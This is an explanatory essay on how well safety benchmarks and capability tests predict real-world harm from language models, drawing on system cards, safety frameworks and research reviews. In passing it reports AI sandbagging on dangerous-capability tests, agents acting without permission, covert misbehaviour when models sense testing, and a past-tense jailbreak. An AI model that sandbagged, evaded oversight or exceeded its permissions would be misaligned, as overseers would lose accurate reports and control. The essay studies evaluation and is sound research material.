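# How Well General Capability Benchmarks Predict Real-World Harm from Language Models

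## What safety tests measure and what counts as harm

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and then generates text or code. When connected to other software, it can also take actions such as sending an email or running a script. Before a company releases a new model, it tests the model and reports many of the results in a system card, a document that accompanies the release. Some tests cover ordinary skills such as mathematics and programming, and others cover hazards, such as whether the model can help someone break into a computer network. Companies and governments rely partly on such tests when they make highly consequential decisions about releases, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park.

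We should rely on safety tests only to the extent that their scores predict harm to people outside the laboratory, and researchers have not settled how well they do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists predicting real-world behaviour and harm from evaluation results as an unsolved problem. Bengio and colleagues write that tests before release often fail to predict how a system behaves once the public has it, and they call this an "evaluation gap".

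### Benchmarks, capabilities and uplift

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, breaks each one down into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems at grade-school level, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the key. Researchers can observe the answers and whether they match the key, but they have to infer the reasoning. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), most AI researchers report benchmark results as if the score and the capability were the same thing.

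A capability is something a model can do and how well it can do it under given conditions. General capability is the broad ability that makes a model score well on many unrelated benchmarks. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do specific tasks that would help cause severe harm, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a bank's software.

A model's capabilities are what it can do, and its propensities are what it tends to do. Writing a persuasive lie on request shows that a model has the capability to deceive, while lying to its user unprompted shows a propensity to do so. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a literature review of evaluation methods, bases its classification partly on this distinction. It also notes that one success proves a model has an ability, but repeated failures don't prove the ability is absent, because better tools or a different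 prompt might have brought it out. Researchers have even induced models to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while maintaining their general scores, a behavior known as sandbagging.

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise use. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose measuring it by dividing performance with the model by performance without it. If 30 of 100 novices complete a procedure using a search engine, and 45 of 100 complete it when they also have the model, the ratio is 1.5. If nobody succeeds without the model but some people do with it, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a flag for the closest scrutiny. The ratio has a weakness as a measure of danger, because a rise from one success in a million to five in a million scores higher than a rise from 30% to 45%.

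Validity is the general word for whether a test supports the conclusions that people draw from it, and three kinds matter for safety tests.

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. This is in doubt for HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) looked for a single trait, a tendency to decline harmful requests, behind models' responses to HarmBench items. It found that several underlying dimensions predicted unseen responses far better than one did, so a single refusal score combines several dimensions.

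A test has predictive validity if its scores predict the outcome people care about. For example, a test of medical knowledge has predictive validity if models that score higher later give patients fewer dangerous answers.

A test has ecological validity if it resembles the situations in which people use the system. A medical test does this better when it describes symptoms in a worried parent's rambling words rather than in textbook prose. Bean and colleagues found complete real-world tasks in fewer than 10% of the benchmarks they reviewed. An artificial test can still predict well, as school examinations sometimes do, but someone has to check that it does.

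### From a score to an injury

A high score on a hazardous subject leads to real-world harm only if the score reflects a real ability, the ability remains in the public product with its safeguards, someone uses it in a way that matters, that use changes what the person achieves, and the result hurts somebody. A benchmark measures only the start of this chain, and only indirectly. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, describes a "proxy-of-a-proxy" in which designers first turn an abstract idea such as safety into a set of prompts, and then reduce the model's replies to a number.

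A score can overstate or understate a model's ability. Models can answer multiple-choice questions correctly by using shortcuts, and some were trained on the test questions and repeat answers they could not have worked out. A low score may only mean that the testers gave the model poor tools.

Even a sound measurement applies to the model as tested, whereas the public uses a product that combines the model with filters, monitoring and any further training the company has added. Safeguards may block access to an ability, but they may also fail. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get round a model's safety training. Later training can also introduce faults. In another experiment they describe, researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make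 errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or offering unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions.

Harm also depends on who uses the product and for what. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University separates evaluations that address "is the model capable?" from those that address "is the model useful?". A clear explanation of a dangerous procedure can cause harm only when someone with a reason to follow it asks for it, and a benchmark doesn't measure how often that happens.

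A determined user may still gain nothing from the model, because the same explanation may be available in a library or the difficulty may lie in manual skill, money or equipment. To isolate the gain, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that experimenters compare people with ordinary tools, the model alone, and people with both. Since nobody can ethically run a trial of real attacks, participants work on safe stand-in tasks, and researchers must still predict real harm from the results. *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, an essay from SecureBio, which makes biological tests, accepts that uplift trials would be the strongest evidence about biological risk but argues that benchmarks keep a definite place in the hierarchy of evidence. That seems right as far as it goes, because researchers can run an inexpensive test on every new model and use the results to decide where a trial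 is worth the expense.

Finally, harm occurs only if the result of the user's actions reaches a victim. A bank may block the fraudulent transfer, or a pharmacist may catch the wrong dose. These defences are outside the model, so they can improve or weaken while the model's score stays the same.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of the questions in a test on some hazardous subject, and an attack requires both correct knowledge and practical skill. All the numbers in this example are invented. An attacker with a search engine has a 50% chance of getting the knowledge right and, after that, a 2% chance of managing the practical work, so the overall chance of success is 1%. With the model's help, the attacker is certain to get the knowledge right, but the practical work is as hard as before, so the overall chance is 2%.

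| Quantity | Invented value | Where a real figure might come from |
|---|---|---|
| People who attempt the attack each year | 100 | Police and intelligence records |
| Those among them who turn to the model | 40 | Usage logs, investigations |
| Share of those who get past the safeguards | 1 in 10 | Adversarial tests of the product |
| Chance of success without the model | 1% | Past attacks, expert estimates |
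| Chance of success with its help | 2% | Uplift trials |
| Injuries per successful attack | 50 | Past attacks |

Suppose that without the model there are 100 attempted attacks a year, each with a 1% chance of success, and that a successful attack injures 50 people. The expected toll is 50 injuries a year. With the model, four attackers get help that raises each one's chance of success by one percentage point. This adds an expected 0.04 successful attacks and two injuries a year.

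The 90% score is only a reason to suspect that the knowledge has become easier to get, and it isn't used in this calculation. The extra harm can change a lot while the score stays the same. If the company publishes the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), anyone can run a copy and remove the safeguards. All 40 attackers then get help, and the extra injuries rise to 20. If a further 100 people who would never have tried without the model attempt an attack with its help, they add another 100 injuries. If a search engine already gave attackers everything the model offers, the extra harm is zero. A weaker model can also do more damage than a stronger one. A model with published weights that scores 70% and raises the chance of success only to 1.5% adds 10 injuries a year, five times as many as the better model with its safeguards.

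Researchers have begun trying to quantify the risk from AI misuse. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) call capability assessments "an imperfect proxy" for risk. They had experts translate benchmark scores into estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage, but they advise against using the exact figures for decisions at this stage. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach and adjust for the conditions of release. They give illustrative figures for cyberattacks but decline to give any for biology, because there are too few recorded deliberate attacks to show how often an attacker would succeed without AI.

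Copyright infringement is a less serious harm, and easier to estimate in dollars. Yu and colleagues start from a HarmBench result in which GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, failed on 0.6% of copyright-related items. To this one benchmark figure they add four assumptions: about 1% of queries try to elicit copyrighted material, 0.2% of infringements lead to litigation, a medium-sized platform handles about 3.6 million queries a year, and damages average about $31,600. They estimate an expected liability of around $10,000 a year, and a hundred to a thousand times that for a very large platform or severe damages. They present this only as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

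### Four sources of harm

The invented example involves an attacker, but much of the harm that language models can do involves no ill intent, and the chain is different in those cases.

In malicious use, a person sets out to cause harm and the model helps. The risk depends on the most help a skilled and persistent user can extract, and on how much this adds to what the same person could do without the model.

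Mistaken advice can harm ordinary users who ask honest questions and act on wrong or unsuitable answers. This harm depends less on the limits of the model's ability than on how it usually responds to ordinary phrasing and whether the user notices the mistake. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) criticises capability and propensity tests for assuming a generic user, when safety depends on who is asking and why. For example, a diet plan that suits most adults may endanger someone with an eating disorder.

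A model can treat groups unfairly without any single reply revealing it. For example, a model that ranks job applicants may give verdicts that each sound reasonable and still mark down one group. Testers can detect this only by submitting many pairs of matched applications that differ in, say, the applicant's name, and comparing the results.

The fourth source is unauthorised action by the system itself, which requires no human intention to do harm. An AI agent, a model that uses tools to pursue a task with little supervision, may delete files or enter a computer system without permission from its user or developer. Written questions about what the model would do are a poor guide, and *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues for placing agents in realistic situations where they could actually misbehave. Realism is hard to achieve because models can notice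 signs that they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, in which suppressing the model's reasoning about its situation led to more covert misbehaviour.

Other classifications divide harms differently. Bengio and colleagues group unreliable answers and loss of control under malfunctions, and leave the discussion of bias to the previous year's edition. They also add systemic risks, which arise from how societies adopt the technology and include effects on the labour market.

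No single test can cover all four, partly because they require different measurements and partly because a better result on one can mean a worse result on another. A model that refuses every medical question won't help a poisoner, but it also won't help a parent whose child has swallowed bleach. A model that knows more chemistry is more useful both to students and to people who want to cause harm. A single safety score that averages over these cases could stay level while one harm fell and another rose. The alternative is a context-specific evaluation, which tests a system for a named use, with named users and a named harm. For example, it could test whether a hospital's chatbot sends callers with signs of a stroke to emergency care.

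### When a harm is speculative

A speculative test is a test for a kind of harm that nobody had observed when the test was designed. The term is neutral and implies nothing about how likely or severe the harm would be. Crash tests for a new type of aircraft would be speculative in the same sense.

Yu and colleagues classed 81% of the 210 published safety benchmarks they reviewed as tests of predefined, known risks, such as toxic language or successful jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards). A risk can fall into this category without having hurt anyone, because the category requires only a verified way for the model to fail, such as a jailbreak that works.

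A harm can also stop being speculative. Murray and colleagues date this change for cyberattacks to 2025, when AI-enabled offence became what they call a concrete example of AI risk, and Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-associated groups now use AI tools in cyber operations. The change shows that the people who worried about this harm early were right, but it is weaker evidence that their tests were good, because a test can target the right harm and still represent it in the wrong form. For example, it might pose well-defined puzzles when real attackers mostly want help increasing the volume of their attacks.

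Anterola and colleagues put the modern rate of successful sophisticated attacks with biological weapons at effectively zero, so developers have had to act without a record of such attacks to consult. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it switched on stricter safeguards against these weapons. In a statement that Ho and Berg (2025) quote in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, the company called the step "precautionary and provisional".

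## How the tests changed between 2018 and 2026

The first safety tests for language software checked for social bias, which studies from 2016 onward had found in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that such software uses to represent words. In mid-2018, two teams released tests for gender bias in coreference resolution systems, programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to. A biased program might link "she" to a nurse and "he" to a surgeon even when the grammar indicates otherwise.

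*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues) traces the history from those two releases to December 2024. It reviews 144 openly available text datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models, including 112 made purely for testing.

### From gender bias to agents

Only nine of the 144 datasets date from 2020 or earlier. Another 16 appeared in 2021 and 17 in 2022, after OpenAI's GPT-3 had drawn researchers' attention to models that generate text. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, researchers published 43 in 2023 and 59 in 2024.

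As the number of datasets grew, their subjects changed. Of the 25 datasets published between 2018 and 2021, 14 tested for social bias, and 13 of those covered gender. In 2022, companies began to release broad collections that covered many kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic, for instance, published two sets of red-teaming conversations, in which people tried to provoke its models into harmful replies. Narrow datasets, which cover a single problem such as flattering the user or leaking private information, also first appeared in 2022 and made up 15 of the 59 datasets in 2024. Röttger and colleagues count 13 datasets from August 2023 onward that were designed to get past a model's safety training.

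The review contains 33 bias tests, so 19 must date from 2022 to 2024, more than from the previous four years together. Their share of new datasets still fell from 56% to 16% because the number of other tests grew faster.

It is less clear how the number of new safety benchmarks per year changed after 2023. Solanke (2026), in *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, catalogues 195 safety benchmarks and finds a peak of 57 in 2023, followed by an 18% fall in 2024 and a steeper one in 2025. Röttger and colleagues, however, found a rise in 2024. The two catalogues have different inclusion rules, and any catalogue is likely to miss some recent work, so the fall may not be real. Solanke sees it as a sign that researchers are turning from producing benchmarks to curating them. Many benchmarks seem to need curation, since 137 of the 195 have stale code repositories and he classes only seven as popular.

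The newest tests examine agents, and many have appeared since late 2023. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, 2026) catalogues 40 of them and finds that two benchmarks can lead to contradictory conclusions about safety. The benchmarks also concentrate more on risks from outside the agent, such as a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, than on risks from the agent itself.

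### What the questions ask

RealToxicityPrompts, from 2020, is typical of the early format. The tester gives the model the beginning of a sentence and measures how toxic the model's continuation is. The format suited models such as GPT-2, which continued text and did not answer questions. Tests with chat-style prompts have since replaced most of these, and Röttger and colleagues argue that the older tests no longer reflect how people use language models.

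BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA, dates from 2022 and tests for stereotypes about nine protected characteristics, such as age and race. Many of its questions leave out the information needed to answer them. An item in this style might describe a young man and an old man in a phone shop and ask which of them can't work the phone. The correct answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that picks the old man has relied on a stereotype.

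WMDP, a 2024 multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, covers material that could help someone make weapons or attack computer systems. Röttger and colleagues mention it as a test of longer-term risk. Its questions resemble those in a specialist's exam. Testers treat a higher score as a warning sign because it means the model knows more of the material.

The two kinds of item differ in how directly they relate to harm. When a model picks the old man, its answer is a small example of the unfair treatment the test is meant to detect. A correct answer about chemistry could lead to an injury only through the further steps described in the previous section, and a legitimate chemist would want the model to give it.

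Very few tests of either kind use the words of real users. About half of the 144 datasets were written by hand, mostly by the researchers who published them. Language models generated all the prompts in 21 of the 102 datasets released since 2023. Of the 59 datasets from 2024, 34 took some or all of their content from older ones, compared with 10 of the 43 from 2023. A new dataset can therefore carry over an older one's assumptions about who is asking and why. Röttger and colleagues add that elaborate jailbreaks may resemble the behaviour of skilled attackers, but we learn little from them about vulnerable people who mean no harm.

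### What developers report at release

A published test can affect a release only if the developer runs it or something like it. To find out what developers ran, Röttger and colleagues looked at the 29 releases behind the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena in July 2024. Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers. Developers had reported at least one numerical safety result for 16 of the releases and none for the other 13, which included GPT-4o, the strongest model at the time.

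Even the 16 are hard to compare. In 11 cases the developer used private test data. Across all 29 releases, developers used only 14 open safety datasets, and six of those appeared just once. The most common, reported in eight releases, was TruthfulQA, a set of about 800 questions that test whether models repeat common misconceptions. Developers often presented it as a test of capability, not safety. BBQ came second, with six releases.

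*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) scored 186 reports that developers had published with their models on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A score of 0 means that the report doesn't cover the subject, 1 that it mentions it vaguely, 2 that it gives concrete results with little explanation, and 3 that it gives enough detail for readers to understand the evaluation. The scores measure only disclosure, so a developer could earn a 3 for a detailed account of a bad result.

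| Quarter | Models released | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental costs | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, third | 4 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| 2023, third | 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2024, third | 22 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| 2025, second | 22 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 2025, third | 11 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 0.18 | 0.66 |

Reporting on bias and the environment fell over these years. In the third quarter of 2025, reporting on bias and sensitive content recovered sharply, while environmental reporting fell further. The recovery is based on 11 models from one quarter, so it is too early to call it a reversal. Some of these changes may reflect which companies released models, especially in quarters with few releases, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within companies. Meta reported in detail on bias for its OPT model and the first two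 generations of Llama, but only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Google and Anthropic showed similar trends.

Outside researchers gave far more detail than developers, with an average score of 2.64 against 0.77. This comparison probably overstates the gap, because a developer that ignores a subject scores zero, while outside researchers are counted only if they have published on it. The difference still matters to readers who rely on system cards, because evidence on bias may exist elsewhere. On other subjects, only the developer has the information, such as how much energy a training run used or what it paid the people who labelled the data. Reuel and colleagues found no outside evaluations of that labour.

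In ten interviews in September 2025, people who worked for model developers gave several reasons for the gaps. One said bias was not a priority at their company, which played it down because of the political climate. Another called the environment a touchy subject on which companies stay silent to avoid looking bad. A third said that bias depends heavily on context and that good tests for it are lacking. Toxic output gets more attention because it embarrasses the companies that buy the models. One interviewee said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

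These accounts come from only a handful of people, and smaller organisations and poorer countries are underrepresented, but they are consistent with the scores. Environmental reporting was common in 2022, so developers knew how to do it, and difficulty alone can't explain why they stopped.

### Why the tests changed

The designers of a coreference system can say in advance what counts as a mistake because the system does only one task. A general-purpose model may write a poem for one person and advise the next about chest pain. Its developer can't list all the uses before release and often lacks the specialist knowledge to test them. Reuel and colleagues give this as a reason for studying only tests that assume no particular use. The natural response is to test the model by itself and hope that the results apply to its actual uses.

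As models became more general, their abilities also became a safety concern. Yu and colleagues observe that GPT-5 is more coherent and knowledgeable than GPT-2, but that people may still judge it more dangerous because GPT-2 could not help anyone design a weapon. There would have been little reason to test GPT-2 for knowledge of weapons.

From 2023 onward, leading developers made such tests a condition for release by adopting written policies called safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Under these policies, the company defines a capability threshold, tests whether a new model has reached it, and adds safeguards if it has.

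OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI judged Astra to have reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. At that level, a model with the right tools and access can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for such a model even when it is used only inside the company. OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of Astra, monitored every session in which it used tools, and required it to pass alignment tests (checks that it stays within the limits people set) before employees could use it widely. Before the launch, OpenAI also announced that only a group of testers would at first have access to the most advanced cyber abilities.

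Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 places the model at the company's first level for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns known weapons, but below the second, which concerns new ones. According to Anthropic, the model still had several weaknesses that had kept an earlier model below the second level, and these limit its ability to replace scarce human experts. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it had already applied to two other models.

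A company with this kind of framework needs tests for harms that have not happened yet, because it has to decide before release. The framework also gives those tests more influence than others, since a score above a capability threshold obliges the company to change how it releases the model, while a worse score on a bias test may embarrass it.

Law pushed in a similar direction. The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those that pose "systemic risk". According to Reuel and colleagues, Article 51 of the Act uses benchmarks to identify such models. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) describes the amount of training computation as the usual criterion, so benchmarks are probably supplementary. The Act's Code of Practice lists capabilities and propensities for developers to assess, including offensive cyber skills, knowledge of chemical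 and biological threats, discriminatory bias, and the ability to evade human oversight. The list covers both existing and hypothetical harms.

Benchmark designers have started to base their categories on government regulation. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) monitors new regulation and uses software to match each policy to an existing category of risk or propose a new one. Other software then writes test prompts for the category in several languages, with little human review. This keeps the test up to date with the law, but the test covers the harms that concern regulators, which may differ from the harms that occur.

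Developers also replace tests that every new model passes, because those tests can no longer distinguish between models. After models came close to the maximum on its earlier tests, OpenAI introduced a set of harder conversations modelled on difficult cases from real use. It has also dropped two older tests of whether hidden instructions can hijack a model. AIR-BENCH Live includes rewritten versions of the 2024 prompts, and 14 recent models scored on average 0.06 points lower on these than on the originals, with safety scores ranging from 0.17 to 0.89 across the models. Such replacements keep a test informative but make it harder to compare results over time. In the Astra card, OpenAI warns that readers generally shouldn't compare its scores directly with those in earlier cards.

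### Did the tests become more general and more speculative?

The reviews can't establish that developers replaced tests of familiar harms with tests of general ability and hypothetical catastrophes. Reuel and colleagues excluded biosecurity evaluations, so their data show that reporting on bias fell but not what, if anything, replaced it. Röttger and colleagues excluded datasets for models that write code, general capability benchmarks, and anything outsiders can't download, and many tests of hacking and weapons knowledge fall into one of those groups. Yu and colleagues found that familiar risks still dominate published safety benchmarks.

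Prandi and colleagues measured how much the standard benchmarks cover of what developers should assess under the European code. They collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), BBQ and TruthfulQA. They then used a language model to label each question with the capabilities and propensities it tested. They had first compared the model's labels with those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions and found substantial agreement.

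By this count, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions, on average, tested for hallucination, in which a model presents false information as fact, and 31.2% tested for unreliable performance. One question can have several labels, so the shares overlap. Only 31 questions in the collection dealt with offensive cyber skills, and 17 with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research.

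Prandi and colleagues show that a regulator can learn almost nothing directly about weapons, hacking or loss of control from a high score on a general benchmark such as MMLU. Any indirect inference depends on assuming that models which are good at examinations are also good at dangerous tasks. Their evidence doesn't support their broader conclusion that developers are "flying blind" about dangerous capabilities. Their survey of five developers found that OpenAI and Anthropic use biological tests from SecureBio, but they didn't include those tests among the six. They also left out coding benchmarks, which arguably provide some evidence of a model's ability to hack. Most of the more than 100,000 questions in their hallucination category come from MMLU, where they counted a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. They acknowledge that this confuses ignorance with invention.

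Documents released with models are better evidence because they show familiar and speculative tests side by side. In mid-2024, developers' five most frequently reported open safety datasets covered falsehoods, social bias, toxic text and red-team attacks. This describes only the testing that developers made public and comparable, and they may also have been testing for weapons knowledge privately at the time.

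By late 2026, the system cards gave tests for severe hazards a prominent place. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, has separate sections on biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to advance AI research. It assesses these hazards right after describing how OpenAI used the models internally. The Astra card had put its tests of everyday conversations in that position. According to passages quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary by thezvi, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first of its publicly released models to reach its "High" threshold for self-improvement.

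Self-improvement is the most speculative of the three hazards because nobody has yet seen the runaway acceleration of AI development that people fear, whereas attackers already use AI in cyber operations.

The cards also contain tests that are closer to ordinary use than anything in the early datasets. OpenAI's October card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has sections on health, mental health, hallucinations and cases that users had flagged. One of its mental health tests uses simulated users who pressure the model over a conversation. The Astra card reports how the model treats users under 18 in six areas, including eating disorders and emotional reliance. Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5 covers bias, child safety, election integrity and even-handedness on political topics, as well as weapons and cyberattacks.

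Developers added tests for speculative harms but kept testing for familiar ones, and some of the familiar tests became more specific. The claim is more accurate about which tests have the most influence. The frameworks tie their strictest safeguards to a few severe hazards, which the company assesses mainly by testing what the model can do. These cards contain no comparable threshold for bad medical advice or discrimination.

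Error rates on the more specific tests may not match those in ordinary use. OpenAI built its harder conversations around cases its existing models were still handling badly, and it states that the resulting error rates don't represent average use. A model that fails 10% of these conversations might fail a far smaller share of the conversations people actually have with it, but readers can't work out how much smaller from the score.

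## The case for testing general capabilities and the case against

Under the safety frameworks, a capability score can change how a company releases a model. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues set out the reasoning for such tests in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), published the same year as the first frameworks. The group included researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and research centres.

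### Testing before the harm occurs

Advocates of testing are concerned about harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Models develop abilities in training that their developers neither intended nor foresaw, and some of those abilities could be enough to cause such harm. Releasing a model exposes it to many more people, and even a restricted release could be disastrous if the model is capable and badly behaved enough. Developers therefore have to find dangerous abilities before release. If they wait for reports of harm, they might first learn of an ability when it causes a catastrophe.

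Shevlane and colleagues want developers to test the model as well as its uses, because a dangerous model can do damage even in a harmless-looking product. For example, a recipe assistant built on a model that can break into computer networks is a hazard if a user can bypass its restriction to cooking. They recommend treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm if someone misused it or if the model itself pursued harmful aims. Their list of nine abilities to test for includes hacking, deception, acquiring weapons and building new AI systems.

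This argument shows that developers need to know about a model's abilities before release, but not that tests can reveal them. Shevlane and colleagues accept much of this objection. Testers can't foresee every route to a disaster, and they may miss abilities the model already has. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step greatly improved its performance. Shevlane and colleagues also warn that companies could release risky models if they trust test results too much, and they call testing necessary but not sufficient.

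They also recommend releasing a model gradually and watching for problems. This works well for harms that appear on a small scale and can be repaired. It is less useful against an engineered epidemic, which might be neither small nor reversible.

### The inability argument

The simplest way to turn a test result into a claim about safety is to show that the model is too weak to do the damage. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, call this an inability argument. They compare it to explaining that a robber won't steal a diamond because the robber is an infant. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. In slightly simplified form, their inability argument has six premises:

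1. A red team, whose members play the part of attackers, has listed the ways in which users or the model itself could cause a given catastrophe.
2. For each plan, the team has designed a safe stand-in task, such that a model that fails the task couldn't carry out the plan.
3. The model fails these tasks even after extra training on examples of people doing them.
4. The extra training would have brought out the ability if the model had it.
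5. The model won't gain the ability while it is in use.
6. The team is about as good at finding dangerous plans as real attackers, or the model, would be.

If all six are true, the model can't cause the catastrophe, no matter who uses it or what safeguards it has. In one of their illustrations, terrorists plan to ask a chatbot for detailed instructions for a biological weapon, and the stand-in task is to correctly answer more than half of a set of questions on the subject. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute, applies the same approach to cyberattacks.

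The argument assumes that the stand-in task is necessary for the harm. If a model can't answer basic questions about a weapon, we can rule out one way of using it to build the weapon, but even if it answers them all, we can't conclude that it will help anyone build one. A low score is therefore more useful to a developer than a high one, provided that the score reflects the model's true limit and the task is in fact necessary.

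In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, says that companies implicitly relied on this reasoning when they used low benchmark scores to justify their releases.

### When models pass the tests

The argument that a model is safe because it lacks a capability can become outdated quickly. Lab-Bench, a set of biology tests, came out in July 2024. By September, according to Transformer, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on its questions about fixing errors in laboratory instructions, close to the roughly 79% scored by human experts with internet access. OpenAI could no longer cite failure on that test as evidence that the model was safe, although the score didn't show that it was dangerous.

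In the same article, from about the start of 2025, the evaluations researcher Buck Shlegeris predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". He was partly right. By late 2026 OpenAI could no longer argue that Astra was too weak to hack well-protected systems, but Anthropic still made an inability argument about Opus 5.5 and new biological and chemical weapons.

Once a model passes a capability test, the developer has to argue that something other than a lack of capability prevents the harm. Clymer and colleagues describe two main options. The developer can argue that safeguards prevent the harm, which testers check by assuming that the model or its user is trying to defeat them and seeing whether the attempt succeeds. The developer can also argue that the model will behave well even when it could do otherwise, which requires evidence about how it will behave. *Safety cases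 for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would have to make this shift and warned that neither kind of argument yet had well-established methods.

A small experiment shows why a capability score isn't enough at this stage. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) tested four models on the chemistry part of WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge. They also turned some of its questions into 39 open-ended requests that a safe model should refuse. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered between 70% and 75% of the chemistry questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10% to 15%.

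Bowen and colleagues reason that if 60% accuracy is unacceptably high, GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards before any release, while o1 might be safe to offer through a service that the company controls. If the limit is 80%, both may be acceptable. They chose these limits for illustration, and 39 requests are too few for a firm estimate, but the comparison shows that models with nearly the same score can require different decisions. Those decisions also depend heavily on the threshold, which can't be determined from the benchmark.

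### An ability and its use

Burden (2024) argues in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that the phrase "dangerous capability" often confuses an ability with dangerous behaviour. Most abilities can be used for harm or good. A programmer who can find a flaw in a bank's software can rob the bank or repair the flaw. Having an ability also doesn't make its owner likely to misuse it. Most people could do serious harm but don't, because of social norms and incentives. Burden concludes that testers should look for the circumstances and incentives that predictably lead to dangerous behaviour.

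Burden accepts measuring abilities but objects to doing it badly. If a system solves 80% of a set of mazes, we learn little unless we know how hard the mazes were. If testers vary the size of the mazes and find the largest that the system can reliably solve, they can predict how it will do on a new maze. Burden thinks tests of dangerous capabilities rarely allow such predictions, because they establish only that a behaviour is possible.

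Defenders of the tests can reply that Shevlane and colleagues proposed separate tests for ability and behaviour. Their rule of thumb assumes misuse to identify the worst case, not to forecast how much misuse will occur. The comparison with people also has limits, because a person's conscience and fear of prison can restrain their use of dangerous skills, whereas anyone who gets past a model's safeguards can use the model's skills. If a model has millions of users, a few with bad intentions may be enough to cause harm.

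This reply justifies caution about a very capable model, but it doesn't rebut Burden's point about prediction. Testers who assume that misuse will happen can't use their results to estimate how often it will.

### Safety and context

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that we usually can't ask whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal's email persuades someone to open a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The malicious part is the web page or attachment, which the model has no access to, so a developer couldn't stop the model from writing phishing emails without also stopping it from writing ordinary ones.

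They make a similar point about biological weapons. Most questions an attacker would ask are about synthetic biology in general, so a model guaranteed never to help attackers would have to refuse legitimate biologists too. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of blocked websites.

Safety engineers have long assessed systems for a particular use and setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a standard definition of a safety case, which says that it shows a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". A crane may be safe on a building site but unsafe on a ship in high wind, so a single test of its lifting power would not be enough to certify it for both.

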